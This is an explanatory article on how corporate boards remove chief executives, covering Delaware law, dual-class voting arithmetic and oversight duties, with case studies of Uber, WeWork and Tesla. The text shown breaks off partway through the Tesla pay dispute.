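# Removing a chief executive after a scandal: boards, founders and the governance of AI companies

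## How a board removes a chief executive, and what stands in its way

A company's chief executive runs it from day to day. The shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints and supervises the chief executive and can dismiss them, usually by a simple majority vote. Yet boards often keep a chief executive accused of misconduct, especially one who founded the company, and some boards that parted with a founder took him back within days or months. Uber, WeWork, Tesla, OpenAI and the Australian software company WiseTech have all faced this problem since 2017. The public also has a stake when the company develops advanced AI, because the board may be the only body with authority over the person who decides what to build and release.

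Some constraints on a board are formal and come from votes, the company's charter, contracts or the law. Others are informal and come from what employees, investors, customers or officials would do if the board removed the chief executive. Directors have to guess at these reactions, whereas they can look up the formal constraints before they meet.

### Who can dismiss whom

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so that state's General Corporation Law governs their internal affairs wherever their offices are. Under subsection (a) of the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who do, unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation (its charter) provides otherwise. Shareholders elect the directors at an annual meeting, as *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* requires. By default, the candidates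 with the most votes win, even if none has a majority.

The statute is vaguer about officers. Section 142 leaves their selection and terms to the bylaws (the company's internal rules) or the board. It lists removal as one way a term can end but doesn't specify who can remove an officer. Boards rely on their general authority under section 141(a) and on bylaws that usually grant the power explicitly. Shareholders cannot normally dismiss an officer themselves. *Gorman v. Salamone*, a note by the law firm Hodgson Russ on a 2015 ruling, describes how Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes, struck down a bylaw that gave shareholders that power. The judge thought it would stop directors from carrying out one of their most important functions. A charter can still reserve the power for shareholders, but few founders need it, because controlling the directors achieves the same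 result.

Shareholders get that control from Section 141(k), which lets holders of a majority of the shares entitled to vote remove any director, or the whole board, with or without cause. If the board is classified, however, meaning that its directors sit in two or three groups with staggered terms, shareholders need cause unless the charter provides otherwise. Cumulative voting, which lets a shareholder cast all their votes for one candidate, also limits removal because a large enough minority can protect a director it supports. A company with neither arrangement cannot adopt a provision requiring cause for removal. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2016) reported that a judge held such a provision invalid in a ruling against Vaalco Energy.

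Under Section 228, unless the charter forbids it, shareholders can act without a meeting, a vote or prior notice if holders of enough votes to carry the decision sign a written consent. A founder with a majority can therefore respond to a dismissal by quickly removing the directors who voted for it. Eldon Klaassen, who held most of the votes in the software company Allegro, tried this after his board replaced him. In the case that followed, he argued that he was still chief executive and that his written consent had removed two directors and filled three seats (Laster, 2013, *Klaassen v. Allegro*). Delaware's Supreme Court left the dismissal standing in 2014 because Klaassen had gone along with it for too long before objecting.

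Many listed companies forbid written consents in their charters and let only the board call a special meeting, which gives directors a little more time. If 13 months pass after the last annual meeting and the company has not set a date for another, any shareholder can ask the Court of Chancery to order one.

### From allegation to announcement

A removal for misconduct usually starts with a complaint to the personnel department, a call to a whistleblower line, a lawsuit or a reporter's questions. The company's own lawyers and personnel staff work for the chief executive, so a careful board has complaints about the chief executive sent to an independent chair or to the directors on the audit committee instead.

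The board may then form a special committee of directors who have no stake in the outcome. Section 141(c) allows a committee of even one director, and the board's resolution can give it nearly all of the board's powers, so a committee can have authority to investigate and recommend, or to decide. Its weak point is the independence of its members. Stock exchange rules exclude a director who has a job at the company or a material business tie to it. Strand (2020), in *Total Control*, pointed out that they do not exclude a director who is the chief executive's friend, or who is grateful to the chief executive for picking them.

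The committee normally hires a law firm that does no other work for management. The lawyers secure emails and messages, interview witnesses, put the allegations to the chief executive and report back, often orally so that the company can keep the findings confidential. Section 141(e) gives directors a reason to pay for this because it protects those who rely in good faith on an expert whom the company chose with reasonable care. An investigation can take months, and the board has to decide at the start whether the chief executive goes on leave or stays at work, with power over the witnesses.

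The directors then vote. A majority of the board makes a quorum, and a majority of those present decides, unless the charter or bylaws require more. On a board of nine, five directors can meet and three can carry the motion. They have to meet because section 141(f) allows a board to act without a meeting only if every director consents, and a chief executive with a board seat can refuse. The bylaws on notice therefore matter, and a board that surprises one of its own members with a vote risks a lawsuit over how it called the meeting. The charter may also give some directors more votes than others, so a majority of the directors may not hold a majority of the votes.

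A board that removes a chief executive needs someone to run the company immediately, so it is in a poor position to vote on removal without a plausible replacement ready. The bylaws determine how the company fills the vacancy, and if they don't specify a method, the board fills it. Boards commonly appoint the finance chief, another senior executive or one of the directors as interim chief executive.

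A listed company must also tell the market. It generally has four business days to file a Form 8-K, the federal notice of a major event, according to Practical Securities Law's *SEC Staff Comments on Director Resignation Form 8-K Timeliness*. Posner, in *Reminder*, a note for clients of the law firm Cooley, wrote that the relevant item covers the retirement, resignation or removal of any director or leading executive, and their pay arrangements. Temporary departures count too. PwC's *Section 217. Item 5.02* reproduces guidance from the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, on a finance chief who temporarily hands over his or her duties. The company must report the handover, and report again when the officer returns. A company with no publicly traded securities ordinarily does not have to file a Form 8-K and can choose how much to disclose.

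### Cause, severance and what a founder keeps

Statutes sometimes require shareholders to have "cause" to remove a director. For a chief executive, cause is mostly a matter of contract, and it affects how much a dismissal costs the company far more than whether the board can dismiss. Employment agreements tend to define it narrowly, as a felony conviction, fraud, wilful misconduct, or a serious breach that the executive fails to put right after written notice. A chief executive dismissed for cause usually forfeits severance and unvested shares, while one dismissed without cause receives a payment, often a multiple of salary and bonus, and may keep some awards that would otherwise have lapsed.

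Boards have practical reasons to pay severance even when the evidence of misconduct is strong. A company that fires a chief executive for cause risks a lawsuit in which it must prove the misconduct with witnesses, in public or before an arbitrator. A negotiated resignation is quicker and quieter. However, Chief Executive's *Coping With Executive Departures* warns that Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises funds on how to vote, treats severance for a voluntary resignation as a "problematic pay practice" and may recommend votes against directors who approve it. The magazine also advises boards to record their reasons and keep all public statements consistent with them. Some contracts let a company recover severance if worse facts emerge later.

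A founder dismissed as chief executive does not automatically lose a seat on the board. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* explains that only shareholders can remove a director, except in limited cases where the court can. In *Kurtz v. Holbrook* (2010) the Court of Chancery struck down a bylaw that would have shrunk a board in a way that conflicted with section 141(k). The court can remove a director only after a felony conviction or a judgment for disloyalty connected with the director's duties, and only to prevent irreparable harm to the company. Many employment contracts therefore require the chief executive to resign from the board on leaving the job.

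A founder who is removed as chief executive still owns their vested shares. They also keep all the votes attached to those shares, unless the charter converts high-vote shares into ordinary ones when the founder leaves.

### The arithmetic of dual-class stock

In a company with dual-class stock, founders and early investors hold shares with extra votes, commonly ten each, while the public buys shares with one vote each. The extra votes are decisive for removals because, under Section 212(a), where shares carry unequal votes, every reference in the statute to a majority of shares means a majority of votes.

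Suppose a founder owns a fraction *s* of the equity, all of it in shares with *r* votes, and everyone else holds one-vote shares. The founder's portion of the votes is

*rs* / (*rs* + 1 − *s*).

A founder who holds 16% of the equity in shares with ten votes each, when all other shares have one vote, has 1.6 / (1.6 + 0.84), or about 66%, of the votes. If the founder's shares have *r* votes each and make up a fraction *s* of the equity, the founder has a majority whenever *rs* exceeds 1 − *s*, which means whenever *s* exceeds 1 / (*r* + 1). At ten votes a share, the threshold is one eleventh, or about 9.1%. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019), in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, illustrate this with a company of 1,000 shares, in which a founder with 91 high-vote shares casts 910 votes and the public, with 909 ordinary shares, casts 909.

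| Votes per founder share | Equity needed for a majority | Votes held with 16% of the equity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 16% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 28% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 49% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 66% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 79% |

(Bebchuk and Kastiel print 18.2% for the five-vote ratio, which looks like a slip, since one sixth is 16.7%.)

A 16% stake is realistic. Strand cites a survey of 71 technology listings in which founders who were still chief executive held 15% of the equity on average. But the formula overstates the founder's voting power when other insiders also hold high-vote shares, as they often do. If early investors own a further 14% of the equity in ten-vote shares, the founder's 16% yields 1.6 / (1.6 + 1.4 + 0.7), or 43% of the votes. High-vote shares often turn into ordinary ones when their holder sells, so as the investors sell, the founder's share of the vote rises back towards 66% without the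 founder buying any shares.

Bebchuk and Kastiel found that, of 122 American companies with a dual-class controller in 2017, 43% gave one class of shares ten times as many votes per share as another, and 8% used a higher ratio. Another 19% had issued shares with no vote at all. A quarter had written the controller's power into their governing documents. For example, the family that controls the New York Times Company elects 70% of its board with less than 11% of the equity. Founders have also become more likely to bargain for such terms. According to *Ousted* (Aran and Pollman, 2023), companies with dual-class stock made up 3% of American listings in 2004, and by 2017–2019 founder-controlled companies with two or more classes made up 19%.

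A founder can dominate with much less than half the votes. In *Shareholder Voting Power* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Jonathon Zytnick, a law professor at Georgetown, reports how often the largest shareholder's votes would decide the outcome across all the ways the other shareholders might vote. Where that shareholder held between 25% and 30% of the votes, they were decisive in more than 80% of those combinations at roughly two thirds of companies, and in more than 99% at nearly one third. Because power also depends on who else owns shares, a 22% holder among thousands of small investors may have more of it than a 35% holder who faces several large funds.

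A large minority stake is more useful for keeping a board seat than for removing other directors. Removing a director under section 141(k) takes a majority of all the votes shareholders hold, whether or not they are cast. A founder with 30% cannot reach that alone, but opponents who want the founder off the board need more than 50 of the remaining 70 percentage points, or over 71% of everyone else's votes.

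Since 2025, Delaware law has treated a person as a controlling stockholder, with the legal duties that go with control, only if he or she has a majority of the votes, the right to choose a majority of the board, or at least a third of the votes plus managerial authority that gives equivalent power. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) objects that this definition leaves out many founders whose influence far exceeds their votes. It also points to section 122(18), a recent addition that lets a board give a shareholder governance powers by contract. Such a contract could give a founder with hardly any equity a say in the board's decisions.

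### The duty of oversight

Directors owe the company fiduciary duties of care and loyalty. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and deliberate. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company, not for themselves or the chief executive. Courts seldom second-guess a decision by informed directors with no personal interest in it, and most charters excuse directors from paying damages for mere carelessness. A shareholder who believes a board ignored misconduct therefore has to argue disloyalty, usually through a Caremark claim.

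The Caremark test takes its name from a 1996 decision about Caremark, a health-care company that had faced criminal charges over payments to doctors. Delaware's Supreme Court settled the test ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter*. Directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up any system for reporting serious risks to the board, or if they had a system and consciously failed to monitor it. In either case, the shareholder who sues must show bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were neglecting their duty.

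William Allen, the judge in the 1996 case, called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. Bad faith is hard to prove against directors who held meetings and took minutes. The claim also belongs to the company, so a shareholder must bring it on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit. The shareholder must first either ask the board to sue or explain in detail why at least half of the directors could not consider that request impartially. Most suits end at this stage, when the shareholder cannot yet question witnesses and has little evidence beyond board papers.

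Some oversight claims get further. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a claim proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, after a fatal listeria outbreak, because the plaintiff alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. The duty of oversight can also cover sexual misconduct. In 2023, in a suit over harassment at McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers owe this duty just as directors do. It later dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded once they learned of the problem.

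As that outcome suggests, the doctrine pushes a board to open a channel for complaints, read what arrives and record its response. It puts very little pressure on a board to dismiss anyone, and directors who investigate properly and then keep the chief executive have little to fear from it.

### Pressure from outside the vote

Founders who hold a majority of the votes can still lose their jobs against their will. Aran and Pollman collected examples, most of them founders who resigned under pressure. Money was one cause. A young company that spends more than it earns needs more money from its investors, and they can refuse regardless of what the charter says. Founders also borrow against their own shares, and if the price falls far enough, the lender can demand repayment or force a sale. The other causes were legal trouble, angry employees, bad publicity and exhaustion. Aran and Pollman also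 cite a study of newly listed companies in which 58% of those with dual-class stock changed chief executive within five years, compared with 62% of those with a single class. The difference was not statistically significant. Those figures include ordinary retirements, so they show only that high-vote shares do not guarantee a long tenure.

The same pressures can protect a chief executive who has few votes. Employees may threaten to leave with the dismissed executive, and investors may sell because they think the company's value rests on one person (key-person dependence). Whether they oppose or support the removal depends on how they think the company would do without its founder, which they may not have considered until the day of the announcement.

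The formal constraints to look for in any particular case are:

- who has the votes to replace the directors, and how soon they could use them;
- what the charter, bylaws and shareholder agreements require for a board decision, including notice, quorum and anyone's right of consent;
- how the chief executive's contract defines cause, and what a dismissal without it costs;
- which legal duties and disclosure rules bind the directors.

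The informal ones are:

- whether employees would leave, or refuse to work for a successor;
- what investors and lenders would do with their money;
- how customers, business partners and government officials would react;
- whether anyone credible is ready to take over.

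## Uber and WeWork: investors push out founders who held the votes

Travis Kalanick at the ride-hailing company Uber and Adam Neumann at the office-rental company WeWork both had enough power over their boards to make a hostile vote hard to win. Investors nevertheless pressured Kalanick into resigning in June 2017 and Neumann in September 2019. Each man kept a board seat when he resigned, and settling what would happen to his shares and remaining influence took far longer than getting him to resign.

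### The Holder review

On 19 February 2017 Susan Fowler, a former Uber engineer, published a blog post alleging that her manager had sexually harassed her and that the personnel department had ignored her complaints or retaliated. The next day Uber hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, and Tammy Albarrán, partners at the law firm Covington & Burling. The board set up a special committee on 1 March to oversee their work. Covington (2018) describes more than 200 interviews, a search of databases holding over three million documents, and anonymous online focus groups with employees. A second law firm, Perkins Coie, investigated 215 complaints of harassment, bullying and retaliation. Uber fired 20 people on 6 June as a result, according to a timeline by WRAL TechWire.

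The full board unanimously adopted all of Covington's recommendations. The first was to "review and reallocate the responsibilities of Travis Kalanick", partly by hiring a chief operating officer to handle daily operations and culture. The lawyers also recommended more independent directors, an independent chair, and a way for compliance staff to take serious complaints to the audit committee without going through the chief executive. They did not recommend dismissing Kalanick, and they evidently expected him to stay, because they asked the board to write a job description separating the new officer's role from his as chief executive.

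On 13 June, the day Uber published the recommendations, Kalanick told employees that he was taking leave for an unspecified period but would be available for "the most strategic decisions". His mother had died in a boating accident in late May.

### The letter in Chicago

A week later, two venture capitalists handed Kalanick a letter at a Chicago hotel from five investors: Benchmark, First Round Capital, Menlo Ventures, Lowercase Capital and Fidelity Investments. Fortune's *Read the Investor Letter That Gave Uber CEO Travis Kalanick a Kick* (2019) reproduces it in full. The investors said they held about 40% of Uber's votes and 28% of its stock, and told Kalanick to "immediately and permanently resign as CEO". They also asked him to fill two of the three board seats he controlled with independent directors, support a search for a successor under an independent chair, and let the company hire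 an experienced finance chief. They wrote that Uber had gone without a properly qualified one for more than two years.

Besides harassment, the investors cited press reports about how senior executives had behaved after a driver in India raped a passenger. They also cited a lawsuit in which Waymo, the self-driving car business of Google's parent company, accused Uber of using stolen trade secrets, and an investigation into Greyball, a tool Uber had used to hide its cars from officials enforcing local rules. Kalanick resigned that evening. Fortune (2017) reported that an Uber spokesman told Reuters the decision "was a surprise to everyone".

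### Why he signed

Kalanick did not have a majority of Uber's votes. Benchmark's *Verified Complaint* (2017), filed that August, states that he held about 10% of the stock and 16% of the votes. Benchmark held 20% of the votes. Aran and Pollman write that Kalanick held most of the voting power, but Benchmark had little reason to understate his share, since it was trying to show that he had too much power.

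Kalanick's main protection was the rules for choosing directors. In June 2016 Uber had expanded its board from eight voting seats to eleven. The holders of a majority of its Class B shares chose seven of the eleven directors, and according to Benchmark, Kalanick and his allies controlled that majority. A voting agreement also obliged the main shareholders to elect whomever Kalanick named to the three new seats. All three were still empty in June 2017, so he could have filled them if the board had threatened to dismiss him. The five investors needed another tenth of the votes to reach an ordinary shareholder majority, and that majority would not have given them control of the Class B seats.

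Kalanick later told the court that he had resigned under duress. In his account, described in Fortune's *Uber Co-Founder Travis Kalanick Calls Benchmark Lawsuit a 'Fabrication'* (2017), Benchmark's partners brought him a draft resignation letter less than two weeks after his mother's funeral, said he had hours to sign it, and threatened a public campaign against him if he refused. Benchmark's complaint is consistent with part of this. In it, Benchmark says it held off from suing for fraud, and from joining other large shareholders in a public effort to remove him, because of the commitments he made when he resigned.

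Kalanick had a lot to lose in a public fight. The judge in the Waymo case had already referred the matter to federal prosecutors for a possible criminal investigation, and his tenth of Uber was worth about $7 billion on paper, based on the investors' figure of $70 billion for the whole company. Benchmark had at least as much at stake, which may be why it tried a private letter first. Kalanick said publicly that he did not want Uber "distracted with another fight", according to DW's *Uber boss Travis Kalanick resigns*.

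### Benchmark v. Kalanick

Kalanick's resignation left control of the board unsettled. About two days later he gave up the seat reserved for the chief executive and appointed himself to one of the three empty seats. He had agreed in his resignation letter that the other two would go to independent directors approved by all but one of the existing directors. But when he received an amended voting agreement with those terms, he replied that he was "not ready to sign".

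Benchmark sued Kalanick in Delaware's Court of Chancery on 10 August. It argued that he had concealed serious misconduct when he sought the three seats in 2016, and that it would not have consented had it known. It asked the court to abolish the seats or, failing that, to make him keep his June promise. Two weeks later it asked for an order stopping him from filling the two vacancies in the meantime, arguing that he was interfering in the search for his successor (Fortune, *Benchmark Ratchets Up Fight Against Uber Co-Founder Kalanick*, 2017). Kalanick called the fraud claim "a fabrication". His lawyers said that Benchmark had known about the events it complained of, that the voting agreement required arbitration, and that his work had turned Benchmark's $12 million investment into more than $7 billion.

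The parties settled, so the fraud claim remained unproven. As Aran and Pollman recount, the settlement was part of a deal in which a group led by SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, bought into Uber. Kalanick sold SoftBank nearly a third of his stake. The board grew from 11 seats to 17, four of them for independent directors, so his three seats fell from 27% of the board to 18%. He left the board in December 2019, after selling the rest of his shares. Investors had taken a day to force him out as chief executive two and a half years earlier.

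### WeWork's listing papers

WeWork leased office buildings, divided them up and rented out the desks. In August 2019 the business, then called The We Company, published a prospectus, the disclosure document for investors in a public share sale. It disclosed that the company had rented space from landlords in which Neumann owned, or had once owned, a significant stake. Other directors also had stakes in some of its landlords. The company acknowledged that it might have got better terms from unrelated parties. It had also lent Neumann money on favourable terms compared with market rates, according to CTech's *WeWork's Prospectus*, and had given him partnership interests worth $5.9 million for trademarks it used in a rebranding. He returned them after the company began trying to improve its governance.

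The company disclosed these conflicts of interest, which is different from admitting misconduct. But the safeguard against future conflicts was weak, because a large deal with an insider could go ahead if either the audit committee unanimously consented or a majority of the board approved, and Neumann could replace the board.

Neumann's high-vote shares carried 20 votes each, and The We Company told investors that he would control a majority of the votes after the listing. The company said this gave him power, through the board, over "the appointment and removal of our corporate officers", including himself. Holders of the high-vote stock would collectively keep their majority until Neumann's high-vote holding fell below 5% of all the shares. The Real Deal (2019) noted that the company also planned to use an exemption from having fully independent committees for pay and governance.

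Investors disliked the terms, and on 13 September the company changed some of them. *WeWork Cuts Power of Founder Adam Neumann* (Turner and Tan, 2019) reports that the high-vote shares would carry ten votes instead of twenty, no member of Neumann's family would sit on the board, and the board would choose any successor. Neumann would also hand over his profits from property deals with the company. By the arithmetic given earlier, halving the votes raised the equity he needed for a majority from about 4.8% to 9.1%. Charles Elson, who directed a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, had already said in Lincoln Daily News' *Founder's grip on WeWork may be hard for investors to stomach* that he wanted someone independent in charge of succession. But he doubted that the succession rules mattered much, because dual-class stock would keep Neumann and his family in control whatever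 happened.

### A listing the company could not do without

WeWork shelved the listing despite the concessions. SoftBank had invested in January at a valuation of $47 billion, but by mid-September people familiar with the plans told Turner and Tan that the company might be valued at as little as $15 billion. They also said that its lead advisers, JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, had concerns about going ahead.

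WeWork lost two sources of money at once, a share sale meant to raise about $3.5 billion and a credit facility of up to $6 billion that it had expected to sign when the sale closed. It had never made a profit. It lost $690 million in the first half of 2019, even after $470 million in interest income, whose origin Axios' *WeWork files for long-awaited IPO* could not immediately explain. Without that income, the loss would have been about $1.16 billion. At that rate, the company's $2.47 billion in cash would have covered about a year of losses.

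Fortune (2019) reported that Neumann had a $500 million personal credit line backed by his shares. If the shares lost much of their value, the lenders could demand cash, more shares or some of his property. Aran and Pollman name JPMorgan, UBS and Credit Suisse as lenders, and one of these banks was also advising WeWork on its listing. Neumann stepped down as chief executive in September and became chairman.

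### What SoftBank paid

In October, SoftBank committed $5 billion in new financing to rescue WeWork, offered to buy up to $3 billion of stock from existing shareholders and brought forward $1.5 billion it had already promised, according to its *Significant Funding to WeWork*. The package totaled up to $9.5 billion, of which $6.5 billion would go to the business. SoftBank's economic stake would rise from around 30% to around 80%, but it would not hold a majority of the votes, according to CTech's *SoftBank Signs Agreement to Take Over WeWork* (2019). Rappler reported that Neumann agreed to leave the board and become an observer, and that SoftBank's Marcelo Claure took over as executive chairman.

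Verdict puts Neumann's original exit package at $1.6 billion. That included nearly $1 billion he could expect from selling shares he already owned, a $500 million loan to pay off his bank credit line, and consulting fees spread over several years.

He did not receive all of it. In April 2020 SoftBank (2020) called off the share purchase, saying that WeWork had not met conditions the parties had negotiated. Neumann sued, as did two independent WeWork directors. The parties settled in February 2021, shortly before a trial. SoftBank (2021) kept the terms confidential, but the Los Angeles Times' *SoftBank settles WeWork lawsuit, leaving embattled co-founder with windfall* (2021) gives the main figures, which came from people familiar with the terms.

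| | Deal of October 2019 | Settlement of February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of Neumann's shares | nearly $1 billion | about $480 million |
| Loan from SoftBank | $500 million | five more years to repay $430 million |
| Fees | consulting fees over several years | $50 million of a promised non-compete fee |
| Legal costs | none reported | $50 million |
| Place on the board | observer | none for a year, then observer only if SoftBank agreed |

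The cash in the settlement comes to about $580 million, most of it for shares. Verdict reports similar fees, with a cash payment of more than $105 million, almost half of it for lawyers. But it also reports that filings showed a $200 million cash payout to Neumann, so he may have received more in total. The settlement accounted for almost $500 million of WeWork's $2.06 billion loss in the first quarter of 2021, according to Bisnow's *WeWork Reports $2.1B Loss In Q1*.

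### When pressure beats a majority

Aran and Pollman use "ousted" for founders who had carefully protected their control but chose to resign under pressure. In their account, these founders leave because their own calculation changes. A founder with a majority of votes can stay in office but cannot make a bank lend, an investor buy shares, an engineer stay or a prosecutor drop a case. As lenders, investors and employees withdraw, the founder's stake loses value, and at some point leaving becomes the better choice. Aran and Pollman do not claim to know where that point lies, and they expect it to differ from one founder to the next.

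Investors can put pressure on a founder by withholding money. A private company has no daily share price to embarrass its founder, which gives the founder some time. But venture capitalists typically invest in instalments, and when cash runs low, an existing investor's refusal to put in more also discourages new investors.

Founders who have borrowed against their shares are also exposed to pressure from their lenders. John Foley and his co-founders held about 58% of the votes at Peloton, the exercise-bike company. He resigned as chief executive in February 2022 after the share price plunged and an activist fund campaigned for his removal. Goldman Sachs was repeatedly asking him for more collateral at the time, but Foley denied that this was the main reason he left. Matthew Salzberg, the controlling founder of the meal-kit company Blue Apron, stepped down as chief executive months after a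 disastrous listing. He gave up the chair in 2021 as the company prepared to raise $78 million.

Legal trouble can have the same effect in a company that still has money. Parker Conrad controlled three of the four board seats at Zenefits, which sold personnel software. He resigned in 2016 after admitting he had written software that helped employees get around state licensing rules for insurance brokers. According to media reports that Aran and Pollman cite, he used his control of the board to bargain for severance and kept his stock.

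WeWork fits Aran and Pollman's argument about money almost exactly, because the company and its founder both needed cash and SoftBank was the investor prepared to supply it. Uber fits less well. The five investors did not mention a cash shortage in their letter, and Aran and Pollman attribute Kalanick's fall to legal trouble, public anger, employee protests and grief. New capital mattered at Uber later, when SoftBank's investment provided the money and the occasion to settle the dispute over board seats. Both founders' control rights helped them more in negotiating their exits than in keeping their jobs.

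Aran and Pollman mostly collected cases of founders who left, and they concede that the frequency of such departures is hard to quantify. Their cases show that pressure can overcome a founder's voting majority, but not how likely it is to do so, because founders who faced similar pressure and stayed are mostly missing from their sample.

### Why an ousting may not last

The conditions that forced a founder out may pass while the founder still has votes and a board seat. Apple's board removed Gilbert Amelio and brought back Steve Jobs after the company had performed badly under other chief executives. Benchmark feared a similar return at Uber, and alleged that Kalanick wanted to fill the board with allies who could reappoint him. Whether or not that was his plan, this fear explains why the investors cared so much about two empty board seats.

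Aran and Pollman think it is relatively rare for founders to return to the same company. Founders much more often start another one. Kalanick went into "ghost kitchens", which cook food only for delivery. Neumann started a residential property company with money from well-known venture capital firms, after his exit had cost SoftBank hundreds of millions of dollars.

Because investors are willing to back such founders again, a founder who expects to start another company has less reason to cling to the old one. Losing the job is also a milder punishment than it appears, so it may not deter other founders much. Venture capitalists want a reputation for treating founders well, and founders know they may need venture capital again, so both have reasons to make a forced departure look friendly.

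### Companies that do not need the money

Investors can pressure a company by refusing to put in more money only when it needs the money and cannot easily get it elsewhere. Meta, Facebook's parent company, is Aran and Pollman's main counterexample. Mark Zuckerberg stayed in charge through a privacy scandal and a fall of more than half in the share price, and they credit Meta's vast cash reserves with protecting him from the financial pressure that brought down Foley and Salzberg. A company with that much cash can fund its plans, pay its staff and fight lawsuits without new investment. Its shareholders can sell their shares, but doing so takes no money out of the company.

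Competition among investors can protect a founder almost as well as having cash, because if one investor insists on the power to remove the founder, another will invest without it. Ellen Pao, who spent seven years at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, writes in *Tech Founders' Absolute Power Is Destroying Company Culture* that founder control became standard in any technology start-up that several investors wanted to fund. The Chinese online retailer JD.com went further than most, with a rule that its board could not formally meet without its founder, even to discuss his own behaviour.

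Investors had indulged the founders of both Uber and WeWork in this way. Benchmark approved Kalanick's three extra seats in 2016, when by its own account it thought he was running the company responsibly. SoftBank valued WeWork at $47 billion in January 2019, although the company had been lending to Neumann since at least 2013. These arrangements became much harder to defend once WeWork had to raise money from public investors, who could refuse.

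Aran and Pollman conclude that a founder's control is strongest in a profitable company that stays within the law. This does not worry them much, because a diversified investor can lose only the amount invested in a badly led company and may earn many times that amount from a well-led one. Their reasoning is less reassuring for employees and customers, who can be harmed by a founder's conduct without sharing in the gains. When investors cannot use funding to influence a founder, employees and customers have to rely more on regulators and courts.

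## Tesla: regulators, courts and a chief executive the board wants to keep

Elon Musk had much less formal protection than Kalanick or Neumann. In 2018 he owned about 22% of Tesla, where every share carries one vote. He publicly acknowledged that he did not have a controlling vote, and a majority of the directors could have dismissed him. Instead, the board worked to keep him, and the pressure on him came from the SEC and a shareholder who owned nine shares.

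### "Funding secured"

On 7 August 2018, during trading hours, Musk wrote on Twitter that he was considering taking Tesla private at $420 a share, and added, "Funding secured." According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2018), his most specific discussion of a buyout had been a meeting of 30 to 45 minutes with a sovereign wealth fund a week earlier, which had not covered how much the fund would invest or what premium shareholders would get. He emailed the idea to Tesla's directors on 2 August, when he thought a deal was about 50% likely. On a call the next day, they authorised him to contact certain investors and report back. He then posted the tweet without consulting the board about it or contacting any existing shareholders. Tesla's shares closed up 11% that day.

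The SEC sued Musk for securities fraud on 27 September and asked a court to bar him from serving as an officer or director of any public company (SEC, 2018). That would have forced him out as chief executive without a board vote. Musk maintained that he had done nothing wrong. He had rejected a settlement that day that included a two-year ban from chairing the board and a $10 million fine, according to people briefed on the talks and cited in ProgramBusiness' *Elon Musk Steps Down as Tesla’s Chairman in Settlement with SEC*. Tesla's shares fell 14% the next day, losing more than $7 billion in value. Many analysts expected a further fall if Musk had to leave, according to PBS's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk, company settle fraud suit for $40M*.

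Musk settled on 29 September, without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the terms the SEC published, he gave up the chair for at least three years but remained chief executive and a director. He and Tesla each paid $20 million. Tesla also had to appoint an independent chair and two new independent directors, and set up a committee to oversee what Musk told investors.

Both sides had reasons to avoid a trial. Tesla had $2.2 billion in cash at the end of June and would need billions more from outside within a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk gets off the ropes with SEC settlement* (2018). Bob Lutz, a former vice chairman of General Motors, told the paper that Musk settled only because he could not raise money while under investigation. The SEC had to consider the shareholders it was meant to protect, and its chairman, Jay Clayton, explained the settlement partly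 in those terms. In *Statement Regarding Agreed Settlements with Elon Musk and Tesla* (2018), he wrote that the "skills and support of certain individuals" might be important to a company's future. Dependence on a key person, which makes boards reluctant to dismiss a founder, seems to have influenced the regulator too.

Removing a chief executive as chair is a partial sanction, because someone else takes control of the board's agenda but the chief executive still manages the company. How much this changes depends on who takes over. Robyn Denholm, already a Tesla director, became chair in November 2018 and still held the post in December 2026, five years after Musk became eligible to be chair again. In 2025 she and Kathleen Wilson-Thompson, one of the two directors Tesla added to satisfy the settlement, made up the special committee that designed the largest pay award in corporate history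 to keep Musk in his job.

### Disputes over the lawyer's review

Tesla also agreed to employ or designate a securities lawyer and to impose mandatory controls on all of Musk's communications about the company, according to the enforcement database at NYU Law. In practice, a company lawyer had to approve some of his posts in advance. One weakness of this arrangement is that the lawyer works for the company Musk runs.

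In 2019 the SEC asked a court to hold Musk in contempt over a post about Tesla's car production, and the two sides resolved the dispute by listing the topics that needed approval. In November 2021 Musk asked his followers whether he should sell 10% of his Tesla stock. Lewis Liman, a federal judge, later wrote that Musk had not obtained approval first, Fortune (2023) reported. When the SEC investigated, Musk asked the court to block part of its subpoena and end the settlement. Liman (2022) refused both requests in *Opinion and Order*. He described Musk as "bemoaning" requirements he no longer wanted to follow now that he considered Tesla "all but invincible", according to Insurance Journal (2023).

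Musk argued on appeal that the SEC was using the settlement to harass him over protected speech. In *SEC v. Musk*, the Second Circuit found no evidence of this and counted only three inquiries into his posts since 2018, including the original one. It held that he could have fought the charges or negotiated different terms, and that changing his mind did not entitle him to reopen the case. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in April 2024 (CNN, 2024).

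Investors also sued Musk over the 2018 post, but in February 2023 a San Francisco jury found him not liable for their losses. If the board had dismissed him in 2018, it would have acted on allegations that he never admitted and for which a jury later awarded no damages. But in July 2026 a judge upheld a different jury's verdict that he had defrauded investors in Twitter, which he bought in 2022, according to Claims Journal's *Elon Musk's Bid to Set Aside Twitter Fraud Verdict Rejected* (2026). The same week another court approved a $1.5 million settlement of SEC claims that he had disclosed his growing Twitter stake too late. *Judge approves Musk's $1.5m SEC Twitter settlement despite 'red flags'* (Stanciuc, 2026) compares that sum with the $150 million that investors allegedly lost. Tesla's board nominated him for another term as a director that autumn.

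### Tornetta v. Musk

A dispute over Musk's pay led Delaware's courts to examine the board's independence. In 2018 Tesla's directors and shareholders approved an award of stock options that depended on his meeting ambitious targets for the share price and the business. More than 80% of votes cast were in favour, according to Manifest's *Tesla Trillion*. He met the financial targets, and the award was worth about $56 billion by 2024.

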